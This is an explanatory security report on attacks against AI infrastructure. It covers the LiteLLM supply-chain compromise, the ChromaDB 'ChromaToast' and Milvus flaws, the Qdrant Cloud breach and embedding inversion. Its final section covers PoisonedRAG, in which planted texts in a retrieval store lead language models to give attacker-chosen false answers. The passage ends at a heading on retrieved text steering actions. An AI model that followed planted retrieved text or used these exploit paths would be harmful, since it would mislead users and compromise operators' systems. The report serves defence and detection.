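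Few victims have confirmed harm. Mercor, an AI recruiting company, said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity. The security company Checkmarx said attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious software. CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack also led to the compromise of a European Commission cloud account, from which attackers took about 91.7 GB of compressed data.

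More cases may follow. The FBI warned on 2 July that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the original attack. SOCRadar later saw a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of data from the campaign. It counted 157 organisations with OpenAI keys in the files, and those keys would be useful to LLMjackers.

Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that they face 14 charges between them and that police allege both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports more than 1,000 compromised organisations, and *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports more than 500,000 stolen credentials. Both figures cover the group's whole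 campaign. The charges have not yet been tested in court.

### What could have stopped or revealed it

The simplest protection was pinning, which means naming an exact version of LiteLLM in the build instructions. LiteLLM's official container image did this and was unaffected. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version each time. A lock file also records a hash of each package, so the installer rejects a file that someone has replaced under the same version number. Pinning Trivy's GitHub component by hash would likewise have protected users from the moved tags. Someone has to review and update pins regularly, or the software falls behind on security fixes. A team that refreshed its lock file while the malicious packages were live would have recorded the malicious version as the approved one.

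Waiting before adopting new releases would have worked too. PyPI suggests three days, for example, and even one day would have been enough in March. But a fixed delay also holds back urgent patches, and attackers tried to exploit LiteLLM's database flaw within days of its disclosure in April. Some update tools therefore exempt security fixes from the delay. After finding the malware, FutureSearch got into the habit of staying a release or two behind, and it later deployed a version with a billing fault that LiteLLM had fixed three weeks earlier (FutureSearch, 2026). Delays also depend on someone else installing a release first. If everyone waited three days, malware that can only be detected when it runs could go unnoticed for three days longer.

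A valid signature shows which pipeline produced a package, but not whether the package is safe. After the March attack, LiteLLM stopped using long-lived publishing tokens and began signing its container images. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that on 21 October an attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make the official pipeline build, sign and publish another malicious version, 1.107.0. GitGuardian (2026) reports that no source links the two attacks.

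If a company had already installed the March packages, network records from its build servers would have been the clearest evidence. A build normally contacts a few destinations, such as PyPI and GitHub, and litellm.cloud would not have been among them. As on a gateway, a firewall limited to approved destinations would have stopped the transfer. The list takes effort to maintain, and builds fail whenever a legitimate address is missing. Many build servers exist for only a few minutes, so the company has to store their logs elsewhere. The records can't show what the attackers took, because the malware encrypted it. CloudSEK adds that when a transfer failed, the campaign's malware could publish the stolen data in a new repository in the victim's GitHub account. Most firewalls would allow that connection, so a SOC also needs an alert for unexpected public repositories.

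Records of file access could have given an earlier warning, since the malware had to read the credentials before sending them. A cloud tool often reads cloud passwords, but few programs read SSH keys, cloud passwords, Kubernetes settings and cryptocurrency wallets within seconds of each other. An alert on that combination should produce fewer false alarms than an alert on any one file. The alert requires monitoring software on laptops and build servers, which slows them slightly and produces many records. It would also miss secrets taken only from environment variables or memory.

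The last chance to detect the theft comes when the thief tries a stolen credential. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that, after the October attack, Wiz saw someone testing stolen AWS keys to find out which AI models they could use, about four and a half hours after the malicious upload. GitGuardian, which sells a decoy service, recommends planting fake credentials among the real ones. Nobody has an honest reason to use a decoy, so a single attempt is strong evidence of theft, and the alert reaches even companies that investigators could not identify from the archive. Decoys are cheap, but they work only if the thief tries them, and by then the real credentials have been stolen too. A company that knows it ran either March version has to replace every secret the machine could reach, without waiting for an alert.

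## The ChromaDB flaw: taking over a vector database server

A flaw in ChromaDB, a widely used open-source vector store, let an attacker make the server download and run malicious code with one request and no password. In the LiteLLM attack, by contrast, companies downloaded the attackers' code themselves when they installed the poisoned packages as an update. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems, disclosed the ChromaDB flaw (CVE-2026-45829) in May 2026 and named it "ChromaToast".

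### A login check in the wrong place

ChromaDB keeps documents and their embeddings in named sets called collections. Some embedding models work better on technical manuals and others on short questions or multilingual text, so whoever creates a collection can choose its model. The request to create the collection can name a model on Hugging Face, a public website where anyone can publish one, and the server downloads and loads it.

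Some of these models come with their own Python code because the standard software doesn't support their design. A setting called trust_remote_code tells the loading software to run that code. Tonglet (2026) explains in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* that ChromaDB let the caller turn this setting on. The server checked only that each extra setting was a simple value, such as a number or "true", and then passed it to the model loader. Three of ChromaDB's embedding options worked this way.

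An attacker could therefore publish a model containing malicious code and ask a ChromaDB server to create a collection with it. The server checked for credentials only after loading the model.

| Step | Order in the vulnerable server | Safe order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the request | Read the request |
| 2 | Download and load the chosen model, running any code that comes with it | Check who the caller is and what they may do |
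| 3 | Check who the caller is and what they may do | Refuse callers without permission |
| 4 | Refuse callers without permission | Remove dangerous settings, then load the model |

Lammerts (2026), in *CVE-2026-45829*, confirmed this the day after HiddenLayer's report. Lammerts, who works for Hadrian, a company that sells automated attack testing, set up a server that required a token. The server rejected an ordinary request without one. But when a second request, also without a token, specified a malicious model, the model's code ran inside the server's process.

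The second request returned a general server error (code 500) because the test model had no weights and failed to load. Tonglet also reports a 500. With a complete model, the server would probably reach the login check and return an ordinary refusal (code 403), so searching the logs for only one of these codes could miss an attack.

The attack works on the Python version of the server from ChromaDB 1.0.0 onward, if two optional machine-learning libraries are installed. Lammerts says most self-hosted installations have them, but gives no count. ChromaDB's other front end, the part of the server that receives requests, is written in Rust and doesn't have the flaw. The standard "chroma run" command and the official container images since 1.0.0 use the Rust front end.

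### Logged-in users can run code too

Moving the login check would only stop attackers who don't have an account. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes a second flaw, CVE-2026-45833, in the function that changes an existing collection. This function checks the caller first, but then loads whatever model the caller names, with the same dangerous setting. Anyone allowed to update a collection can therefore take over the server, including an attacker who has stolen the password of the job that loads new documents. The flaw goes back to version 0.4.17, so staying on a release older than 1.0.0 is not enough to avoid it.

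Lammerts describes another variant, in which a logged-in attacker saves a reference to a malicious model in a collection's settings. ChromaDB's client software reads those settings from the server and loads the model when it next needs an embedding. The model's code then runs on the client machine, which could be the one running the agent's orchestration layer. A correct login check on the server wouldn't prevent this either.

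The proposed fixes differ in how much they remove. Tonglet would delete all the extra settings from requests to create a collection. Lammerts would delete five named settings, including trust_remote_code, which keeps useful options but is safe only if the list is complete. Under both proposals, a caller with permission could still choose any public model. Allowing only models approved by the operator would be stricter, but would make ChromaDB less flexible.

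### Disclosure without a fix

HiddenLayer first wrote to Chroma, the company that develops ChromaDB, on 17 February 2026. It tried other addresses a week later, went through the industry group IT-ISAC on 5 March, and tried every channel and social media one last time on 16 April. It still had no reply when it published on 18 May, 90 days after the first message. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* says that an independent researcher, Azraelxuemo, reported the flaw to Chroma in November 2025 and also got no reply. SecurityWeek asked Chroma for a statement, but its article doesn't include one.

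Lammerts instead says that HiddenLayer reported the flaw on 28 November 2025 and that Chroma acknowledged it on 16 December. Lammerts is probably attributing Azraelxuemo's report to HiddenLayer. The claim that Chroma acknowledged the report conflicts with both discoverers' accounts, though Lammerts also says that Chroma then ignored more than ten follow-up messages.

Chroma released version 1.5.9 shortly before the disclosure. The cloud-security company Orca Security lists versions up to 1.5.8 as vulnerable and advises upgrading to 1.5.9, but notes that nobody had confirmed the fix. Lammerts tested 1.5.9 and found the flaw still there, so upgrading alone does not protect a server. The 29 June entry in OSV's *Vulnerability Database*, a public list of flaws in open-source software, is marked "No fix available". According to PyPI's *Chroma*, the project publishes new versions on Mondays, but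 1.5.9 was still the newest on 25 October.

The best available remedy is the Rust front end, but according to Chroma's migration notes, version 1.0.0 removed the built-in login options. An owner who replaces a password-protected Python server with the Rust one could therefore stop strangers from running code but let them read and delete every document. A proxy that checks each caller's token can prevent this, and the Chroma Cookbook, a guide to running the database, shows how to set one up. The proxy can also protect a Python server by blocking strangers' requests before they reach ChromaDB, provided that it covers both the current interface and the older one, which owners can't switch off.

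Sources disagree on whether attackers have exploited the flaw. PT Security's *PT-2026-41683* lists it as actively exploited, but no known incident report supports this. Orca found no confirmed exploitation when it wrote about the disclosure, and CISA hadn't added the flaw to its catalogue by 19 May. Working exploit code has been public since then, and the request is simple, so the lack of known victims doesn't justify delaying a response.

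### What the 73 per cent counts

Tonglet reports that 73 per cent of the internet-exposed ChromaDB servers HiddenLayer found through Shodan run version 1.0.0 or later. The figure doesn't measure what share of all ChromaDB installations is exposed to the internet. Most may be on private networks or laptops, which Shodan can't scan.

The 73 per cent of exposed servers that SecurityWeek calls "affected" may include some that attackers couldn't take over. HiddenLayer counted servers by version number, and the Rust and Python front ends share version numbers, but only the Python one is vulnerable. Suppose a scan finds 1,000 exposed servers, 730 of them running version 1.0.0 or later. If 80 per cent of those 730 use the Rust front end, only 146 run the vulnerable Python server, and some of those might lack the libraries that the attack needs. The 80 per cent is invented for this example because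 nobody has published the real share, which could be high, since the official images use Rust.

HiddenLayer doesn't give the number of servers behind its percentage. PT Security cites more than 4,500 instances found through FOFA, another search engine for internet-connected machines. Multiplying that count by 73 per cent would mix two surveys that probably found different servers, and either survey may include honeypots.

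Download counts are even less useful here, because many programs use ChromaDB as a library and never start its server. Tonglet gives a figure of 13 million downloads a month, which includes those programs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832*, an entry on a related flaw, says the company's AI products include a vulnerable version of ChromaDB but don't run the Python server as their default interface. A software inventory would still flag those products.

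Owners can test directly whether a server is vulnerable with a check published by Lammerts, which requests a model that doesn't exist. A vulnerable server tries to load the model and mentions it in the error message, while a protected server rejects the caller before trying to load anything. The check runs no code on the server.

### The open management port in Milvus

Milvus, another open-source vector store, had a flaw in February 2026 that gave strangers access by a simpler route. Large server programs often have a second network port for administrators, where monitoring software collects figures such as memory use. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026), published by Croatia's national cybersecurity team, reports that Milvus opened such a port, 9091, by default and offered its full programming interface there without a login. Anyone who could reach the port could change data and manage the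 database's user accounts, even if the main port required a password.

The port also offered a debugging function that evaluated expressions, which are small pieces of program logic, inside Milvus. The function required a token, but Milvus derived it from a setting with a known default value, so an attacker could predict the token on any server that still used the default. CERT.hr doesn't describe how far an attacker could get with these expressions, but they at least allowed actions beyond the normal functions of a database.

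The Milvus developers fixed both problems in versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10. Firewall rules still matter after patching, because administrators tend to write rules for the port that applications use and may open the management port widely for monitoring.

### Control of the server and access to the data

ChromaToast and the Milvus flaw have similar security scores but need different responses. Red Hat gives ChromaToast a preliminary 10 out of 10, and the Milvus flaw scores 9.8.

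| Flaw | Login needed | Reach into stored data | Running the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, CVE-2026-45829 | None | Everything on the server | Yes |
| ChromaDB, CVE-2026-45833 | Account that may update collections | Everything on the server | Yes |
| ChromaDB, CVE-2026-45832 | Any valid account | Collections of other tenants | No |
| Milvus, CVE-2026-26190 | None | All data and user accounts | Expressions inside Milvus |

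A tenant is one customer or team on a shared database. In CVE-2026-45832, ChromaDB's older interface didn't pass the requested tenant to the permission check, so a user could access another tenant's collections. Red Hat says the flaw doesn't allow code execution.

An attacker who can reach only the data is limited to the database's own functions. Deletion is the easiest misuse to notice because the agent suddenly finds no documents, and the company can restore a backup or recompute the embeddings from the original files. Changes are harder to find, and an altered passage could keep influencing the agent's answers, so the company has to compare its collections with a clean copy. The company can't undo a theft of documents, and storing only embeddings gives limited protection because attackers can sometimes recover text from them.

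An attacker who runs code on the server can do all of this and also take secrets unrelated to the documents. Lammerts lists keys for embedding providers and for the cloud storage behind the database. The attacker can also copy the database's files from the disk without sending a query that the database would log, so a clean query log after ChromaToast doesn't show that the documents are safe. The owner has to rebuild the server and replace every credential it held. After unauthorised access to Milvus, an owner who finds no use of the debugging function may be able to keep the machine, but has to look for accounts the intruder created.

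### What a defender would see

So few programs normally connect to a vector store that unfamiliar callers are fairly easy to recognise.

| Sign | Record | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar caller creates or updates a collection, even if the request fails | Proxy or database request log | New application; developer's test |
| Database server contacts Hugging Face | Firewall or domain-name log | Server loads an approved embedding model |
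| New folder for a model's custom code | File records | Approved model that needs such code |
| Database process starts a shell | Process ancestry | Maintenance script |
| One caller reads whole collections | Request log; volume of outgoing data | Backup, migration or new embeddings |
| Requests for data or accounts on Milvus port 9091 | Network log or proxy | Old administration script |

Contact with Hugging Face is most useful as a sign of an attack when another service computes the embeddings, because the database then has no reason to download a model. A company with this setup can also block the connection. An attacker who can already place files on the server could get around the block by naming a local folder in the request. ChromaDB would then download nothing, but the loading software may still leave a copy of the model's code in its cache folder, `transformers_modules`.

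A larger problem with relying on process ancestry is that it misses attacks that stay inside the server process. In Lammerts's test, the malicious code ran under the same process number as the server, and a new process appeared only because the code ran a separate command to identify the user. An attacker who reads files and sends them out from within the server process starts no new process, so only the outgoing connection reveals the theft.

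Lammerts also offers a draft alert rule for request logs, but it would need changes. It fires on any creation request that mentions either trust_remote_code or the name of a common embedding option, so legitimate use of that option would trigger critical alerts. It also doesn't cover requests that update a collection, so it would miss CVE-2026-45833. Alerting only on requests that include trust_remote_code, whether they create or update a collection, would fix both problems. The rule depends on the contents of each request, which ordinary web logs leave out, so the company would need a proxy that inspects them. That proxy could refuse any request with trust_remote_code switched on, unless the company has a model that needs it.

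On Milvus, a monitoring program reads performance figures from port 9091 and doesn't need to fetch documents or create users. All of these requests look the same in a network log that records only addresses and ports, particularly if an intruder works from the monitoring machine. The path of each request would distinguish them.

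## The Qdrant Cloud breach of late 2026

A company that rents a vector store doesn't have to patch flaws like those in ChromaDB and Milvus, but it relies on the provider to protect its own passwords. Qdrant, a German company, develops an open-source vector store and runs it for customers as Qdrant Cloud. In late November 2026 an intruder gained administrator access to part of that service. Qdrant has confirmed the access, but by 6 December it hadn't established whether the intruder took data from customers' databases.

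### From automation credentials to customers' clusters

Most of the public detail about the breach comes from *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* (Antipov, 2026), which summarises the notice Qdrant sent to its customers.

Qdrant Cloud stores each customer's documents and embeddings in that customer's own cluster, a database running on one or more machines. Separate management systems create, upgrade and back up the clusters. The intruder entered the management systems with stolen credentials that Qdrant used to automate internal tasks. With administrator rights there, the intruder obtained further credentials for the systems that run customers' clusters. Qdrant hasn't said how the intruder got the first set of credentials.

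Automation credentials are useful to a thief because a program can't confirm a login on a phone, and its activity at night doesn't look suspicious. They can also go unchanged for years. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) describes an October breach at Zeabur, a platform for running applications, in which an intruder used the company's own leaked credentials and read about 3.2 million records of customers' environment variables. Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired, and the company had not changed them since January 2024. It missed them when it replaced credentials after an earlier breach in August.

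Qdrant noticed suspicious activity on 3 December. From 15:10 to 15:55 UTC that day, a change to database credentials disrupted the web console, the cluster management API, and software downloads for customers who host Qdrant themselves. Antipov presents this as interference by the intruders, who were still active after Qdrant had detected them. Service returned once Qdrant reset the credentials. The notice, as Antipov reports it, doesn't mention failed database queries, so customers' agents may have worked normally throughout.

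Four hours later Qdrant announced maintenance in six regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud and warned that some machines might restart, according to outages.live's *Qdrant Cloud* (2026), a page from a service that copies providers' status updates. On 6 December Qdrant began replacing the machines in the same regions. Qdrant's *Security maintenance* (2026) calls the work in Southeast Asia urgent and says that each cluster there would be offline for about 30 minutes. Qdrant scheduled the last region, in the eastern United States, to finish at 22:45 UTC.

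None of these maintenance notices mentions the breach, so the link is only an inference. The timing fits, and a provider would replace machines if it feared that intruders had left programs on them, but an urgent patch could require the same work. Qdrant Cloud also runs on AWS and Google Cloud, and the focus on Azure doesn't show that the intruder stayed out of those two.

A SOC that relied on the status feed might have seen no sign of trouble on the afternoon of 3 December. *Qdrant Cloud outage, Dec 6 2026 (ongoing)* (outages.live, 2026) lists Qdrant's incidents over 90 days and has no entry for the 45-minute disruption. Either Qdrant posted no update or outages.live missed it. The site also lists a 12-minute outage in Azure's Southeast Asia region around 25 November, close to the first access, but nothing connects the two.

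### What Qdrant could not rule out

To take a customer's documents, the intruder would have had to use the second set of credentials on that customer's cluster and then copy the documents. Qdrant has not established whether either step happened. Nobody has published the number of affected customers, the intruder's identity or the amount of data at risk.

The intruder also had credentials that gave read access to the user directory, which holds customers' names and email addresses. Like many systems, Qdrant's didn't log reads, which are far more frequent than changes. The logs therefore can't show whether the intruder copied the whole directory or never opened it.

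A little probability shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks at the logs, that the intruder copied the directory, and *d* the chance that the log would record such copying. If the log shows nothing, the chance of copying becomes:

P(copied, given no record) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 30 per cent. If the log would catch copying 95 times out of 100 (*d* = 0.95) and shows none, the chance that copying occurred falls to about 2 per cent. If the system doesn't log reads, *d* is zero and the chance stays at 30 per cent, however carefully investigators search.

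Qdrant's documentation says the company restricts and audits access to its infrastructure, but the audit evidently didn't cover these reads. Qdrant has since expanded its logging, which will help with future incidents but can't reconstruct this one. It has also warned customers about fraudulent messages that use the breach as a pretext, and says its staff will not ask for passwords, keys or payments.

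A breach at TiDB Cloud, another hosted database, had a clearer outcome. Heaton reports that its operator, PingCAP, established that the thief copied internal data between 9 September and 7 October. PingCAP also found that one exported table held customers' encrypted API keys, so customers knew which secrets to replace. As in the Qdrant breach, the thief had used stolen credentials for an automated account.

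Qdrant's customers may have to make legal decisions with much less information. Qdrant's *Data Processing Agreement* makes the customer the controller of any personal data in the database and Qdrant the processor, which handles the data on the customer's behalf. Under EU law, a controller must normally tell the regulator about a personal-data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A customer who waits for Qdrant to finish investigating could miss that deadline.

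### What a stolen vector store reveals

In many systems a thief wouldn't need to decode the embeddings, because the source text is stored beside them. Antipov notes that a Qdrant record can also hold metadata. File names, authors and access labels can show a thief which projects exist and which documents the company most wants to protect.

Some companies keep the text elsewhere and store only embeddings with reference numbers. An intruder who can use the same embedding model can still test guesses, for example by embedding "we will close the Leeds office in March" and looking for a very close match among the stolen embeddings.

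Recovering text that the thief can't guess is harder. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treated it as a search for the text *x* whose embedding φ(*x*) lies closest to the stolen embedding **e**:

recovered text = the *x* that maximises cos(φ(*x*), **e**)

One trained model guesses the text from the embedding **e**. The method then embeds that guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to write a better one. After many rounds, the method recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly. It also recovered full names from clinical notes.

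The researchers recovered 92 per cent under favourable conditions. The passages were only about two dozen words long. RAG systems often store passages of several hundred tokens, and exact recovery was much rarer with longer text. The researchers also knew which embedding model had produced the lists, could send it as much text as they liked, and had trained their own models on a large number of its outputs.

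Attacks published in 2025 need less access to the embedding model than earlier ones, but recover less of the text. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, eliminated the special training and greatly reduced the number of queries to the embedding model. Their method recovers the main meaning of a text more reliably than its wording. Jha, Zhang and colleagues, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, needed no access to the original embedding model. Two models give the same text different numbers, but the pattern of distances among many texts is similar in both. The researchers trained a translator to match the overall pattern from an unknown model to that of a known one, without any pairs of embeddings known to come from the same text. The translated embeddings were good enough to classify documents and infer facts about them.

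Keeping the name of the embedding model secret is weak protection, because the translator learns from a large batch of embeddings and a stolen vector store supplies one. Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, a post on a Taiwanese developers' site, notes that OWASP's 2026 entry on vector stores lists both recovering text and testing guesses as risks. Removing the source text still limits the damage, because a thief then has to work to recover it and gets only part of it, with errors. Even so, a company should treat its embeddings as confidential documents.

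### Keeping customers apart

Qdrant runs each customer's cluster in restricted containers, with network rules that keep other customers out, and encrypts the stored data. These measures are designed mainly to stop one customer from reaching another. They offer less protection against an intruder with administrator rights, who may be able to change the network rules or read data that the running database has already decrypted. Encryption had a similar limit at Railway, a hosting platform. According to Heaton, Railway said in October that an intruder might have obtained decrypted copies of some customers' settings.

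Many companies that rent a cluster have customers of their own, and often keep all their customers' passages in one collection, with a label on each passage. The software then has to make sure that a search returns only passages the user may read. The similarity score can't do this because it measures only how well a passage fits the question.

Eric demonstrated the problem with three invented refund policies for two tenants, Alpha and Beta. Alpha's approved policy allowed 30 days, an unapproved one allowed 180, and Beta's allowed 365. In the test, an Alpha user asked how many days customers had to request a refund. The unapproved policy and Beta's policy used wording close to that question, and the search returned only the best match.

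| Passages in the store | Search limited to Alpha | Best match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha's approved policy | Yes | Alpha, 30 days | 0.716 |
| Alpha's approved policy and Beta's policy | No | Beta, 365 days | 0.805 |
| Alpha's approved policy and Beta's policy | Yes | Alpha, 30 days | 0.716 |
| Alpha's approved and unapproved policies | Yes | Alpha, 180 days (unapproved) | 0.783 |

Without the restriction, the search returned only one passage, Beta's private policy. If a developer searched everything and then deleted other tenants' passages from the results, the Alpha user in this test would get nothing. The missing result would also hint that another tenant had a document on the subject. Response times and the number of results can leak the same information.

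The safe order is to check access first, then rank only the passages the user is allowed to see. Qdrant can do both in a single query. The server must identify the tenant from the user's verified login, because an attacker could change a tenant name sent with the question. The software must also apply the tenant label in every search for the restriction to work. Even a correct label can fail if the database checks permissions wrongly, as in the ChromaDB flaw that exposed other tenants' collections.

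Eric's test shows how the failure happens but doesn't measure how often. Its three documents were written to demonstrate the failure, and all five runs of each scenario returned the same search result. The last row of the table also shows that access checks can't detect a bad passage filed under the right tenant.

Restrictions inside the application would not have stopped the Qdrant intruder from reading a cluster through administrator access. Using separate clusters, each with its own credentials, can limit the damage from one stolen database key, but not from credentials that give access to the systems all the clusters run on.

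### What a customer can check alone

Antipov reports that Qdrant advised customers to replace their clusters' API keys, check any available logs for unauthorised connections, and look for unexpected changes. Qdrant says it never stores these keys in readable form, which should make them harder to steal from its systems. Replacing them still takes little effort compared with the possible loss. Customers should save their logs first. Their search should cover activity from well before the end of November, because Qdrant hasn't given an exact date for the first access. It should extend to the time the customer replaced the last key, rather than ending at 3 December.

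The most useful record is an audit log that Qdrant announced in April 2026. It records every operation made through the database's API, including queries, changes, deletions and snapshots, along with the user and key responsible. A customer without this log would have to rely on records from its own applications, which wouldn't include requests that an intruder sent directly to the database.

| Question | What the customer can examine | What only Qdrant can see |
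|---|---|---|
| Did someone use a stolen database key? | Activity by key, user and time; network addresses, if a log records them | Connections made within Qdrant's own systems |
| Did someone copy a collection? | Long runs of reads; unexpected snapshots | Copies of disks or backups |
| Did someone change records? | Comparison with the original documents | Changes made directly to the database's files |
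| Did someone alter the account? | Users, roles and keys shown in the console | Administrator logins to the management systems |
| Did the intruder leave programs behind? | Nothing | Process and file records from the machines |

Misuse of a key is easiest to detect when each application has its own. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Qdrant's keys can be limited to one cluster or collection and made read-only. If only the job that loads new documents can write, a change made with any other key deserves investigation. An unfamiliar network address is weaker evidence of misuse for applications in the cloud, because their addresses change often. Customers can reduce this uncertainty by allowing connections only from a fixed range of addresses, which Qdrant supports.

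A bulk export can appear as thousands of reads that move steadily through a collection, while an agent's searches usually fetch a few passages at a time. The amount of data read can also indicate an export. The embeddings in Eric's test had 768 numbers each, so at four bytes per number, a million of them take up about 3 GB, not counting any text. Backups and migrations produce similar traffic, so the customer has to compare the times of the reads with its own scheduled jobs.

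A snapshot lets a thief copy data faster because it packs a whole collection into one file. The theft may leave only two or three log entries, too few to trigger an alert based on request counts. Few applications create snapshots outside a regular schedule, so every unexplained one is worth checking.

A customer can find changed records by comparing each stored passage with the original document and looking for passages that have no original. The embeddings also need checking, because an intruder could leave a passage's text alone and replace its embedding, so that searches never find it or find it for the wrong questions. Recomputing the embeddings with the same model and comparing them with the stored ones would reveal this, although the comparison has to allow for rounding. In Eric's test, two ways of calculating the same similarity score differed in the eighth decimal place.

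If all these checks come back clean, it is less likely that someone misused a customer's key. As with ChromaToast, though, clean results do little to rule out an intruder who copied files straight from the disk. Customers can ask Qdrant whether the second set of credentials could open their cluster, whether anyone used it there, and whether the company's logs would have recorded a copied disk or backup. If the logs would not have recorded such copying, the first two answers are less reassuring.

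Customers who run the database on their own infrastructure hold much of this evidence themselves. Qdrant says it has no access to stored data, keys, backups or database logs in the Hybrid Cloud version, and customers can monitor the machines directly. They also have to secure those machines, and Qdrant warns that a self-run copy of the open-source database doesn't require a login by default.

Hybrid customers still depend on Qdrant's management console and software downloads, and the disruption on 3 December affected both. Antipov doesn't report that the intruder altered any software, but says Qdrant hasn't explained how much the breach affected each version of the service. Qdrant signs its container images, so hybrid customers can check that an image came from Qdrant's build process. A signed image can still be malicious, as LiteLLM's October release was.

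## PoisonedRAG: false documents in a retrieval store

Qdrant's customers had to check their collections for altered passages because a few false ones can change what an agent tells its users. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first paper to demonstrate this in detail. In the paper, the attacker chooses a question and a false answer, gets a few short texts into a retrieval store, and waits for someone to ask the question. The attacker can't read the rest of the store or query the language model.

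### What a planted text has to do

A planted text works only if it is among the few passages the store returns for the question (the retrieval condition) and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it (the generation condition). In one set of tests, texts made only to be retrieved filled every place in the search results but produced the attacker's answer to just 3 per cent of questions. Texts made only to mislead the model filled about half the places and produced the attacker's answer to 69 per cent.

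In the main experiment, Zou and colleagues used three public question sets, each with its own store. They picked 100 questions from each set, chose a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The system retrieved five passages for each question.

| Question set | Passages in the store | Planted share of retrieved passages | Success with Google's PaLM 2 | Range across eight models |
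|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% | 89–96% |

These results are for an attacker who didn't know which embedding model the store used. An attacker who knew the model got more planted texts retrieved, but didn't consistently have a higher success rate. Without an attack, the system answered 70 to 83 per cent of the questions correctly, so most of the successful attacks changed answers that would have been right.

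The planted texts appeared in the results for 3 of 1,000 unrelated questions and changed none of the answers. An owner who tested a poisoned system with random questions would probably find nothing wrong.

### Why a large store gives little protection

Five texts among 2.7 million passages may seem negligible, but a vector store doesn't pick passages at random. Suppose a question has the embedding (1, 2, 2), an honest passage (2, 1, 2) and a planted passage (2, 3, 6). The cosine scores are:

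honest passage: (1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2) / (3 × 3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

planted passage: (1×2 + 2×3 + 2×6) / (3 × 7) = 20/21 ≈ 0.95

The planted passage ranks first because no other passage scores above its 0.95. Adding a million documents about printers and holiday rules would not change its rank, because they would score lower. It would drop out of the top five only if five other passages matched the question better.

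Zou and colleagues tested this with 21 million Wikipedia passages, and the attack still succeeded for 94 to 100 per cent of questions. By default they scored similarity with the dot product, which doesn't divide by the vectors' lengths, but cosine similarity gave similar results.

Retrieving more passages helps more than storing more, because genuine passages then share the prompt with the planted ones. When the system retrieved 50 passages instead of five, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99 to 41 per cent, which is still high given that only a tenth of the retrieved text was false. Longer prompts also cost more, and an attacker can respond by planting more texts.

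### How far the laboratory results carry over

The main experiment favoured the attacker, who could fill all five places in the search results. When only one of the five retrieved passages was planted, the attack succeeded for 44 to 54 per cent of questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The one-in-five result shows that a planted text can succeed when most of the retrieved passages are genuine, but it doesn't settle that claim, because a genuine passage can be about the right subject without answering the question.

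The scoring also favoured the attacker, because Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. In one case, GPT-4 replied that John Williams wrote the music for "Phantom of the Opera" in an alternate universe but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours, and this counted as a success. When people judged GPT-4's answers on NQ instead, the attack's success rate fell from 97 to 92 per cent.

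The difference can be much larger with a single planted text. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack on Llama 3, an open model from Meta. With one planted text per question, 60 of 100 responses to HotpotQA questions contained the false answer, but a language model acting as judge found that only 35 endorsed it. Seventeen responses had contained the false answer before the attack.

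Results also vary with the subject. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran PoisonedRAG on six stores and measured success rates from 10 per cent on a collection of arguments to 97 per cent on HotpotQA, averaging 53 per cent. Planted texts took at least 79 per cent of the retrieved places in every store, so most of the variation came from how the model responded. On the fact-checking set FEVER, Jin and colleagues measured 28 per cent where Zou and colleagues had reported 97, though the two teams used different models and scoring. The often-quoted 90 per cent success rate therefore applies to short factual questions under one set of conditions.

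An attacker also needs a way into the store. Anyone can try to edit Wikipedia or publish a web page, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. A company's private store has fewer ways in. The most likely are through an employee, a supplier whose files the loading job accepts, or a server flaw like ChromaDB's that gives an intruder write access. A store that automatically takes in support tickets or shared folders is much easier to poison than one limited to approved manuals.

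The attacker in the experiments knew the exact wording of each question. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions, the attack's success rate fell only to between 79 and 93 per cent. But these rewordings kept the full meaning, and real users often ask vague questions or refer to something earlier in the conversation. An attacker could easily guess some questions, such as how long customers have to request a refund.

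A larger model offered little protection in Dahal and Xiong's tests. With one planted text, the false answer appeared in 57 of 100 replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 60 of 100 from the 8-billion-parameter version. The models in these experiments are now old, and none of the three teams tested a current leading commercial model on false documents. Such a model might reject a claim that contradicts well-known facts, but it can't check a company's refund period without an accurate document that states it.

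### When retrieved text steers actions

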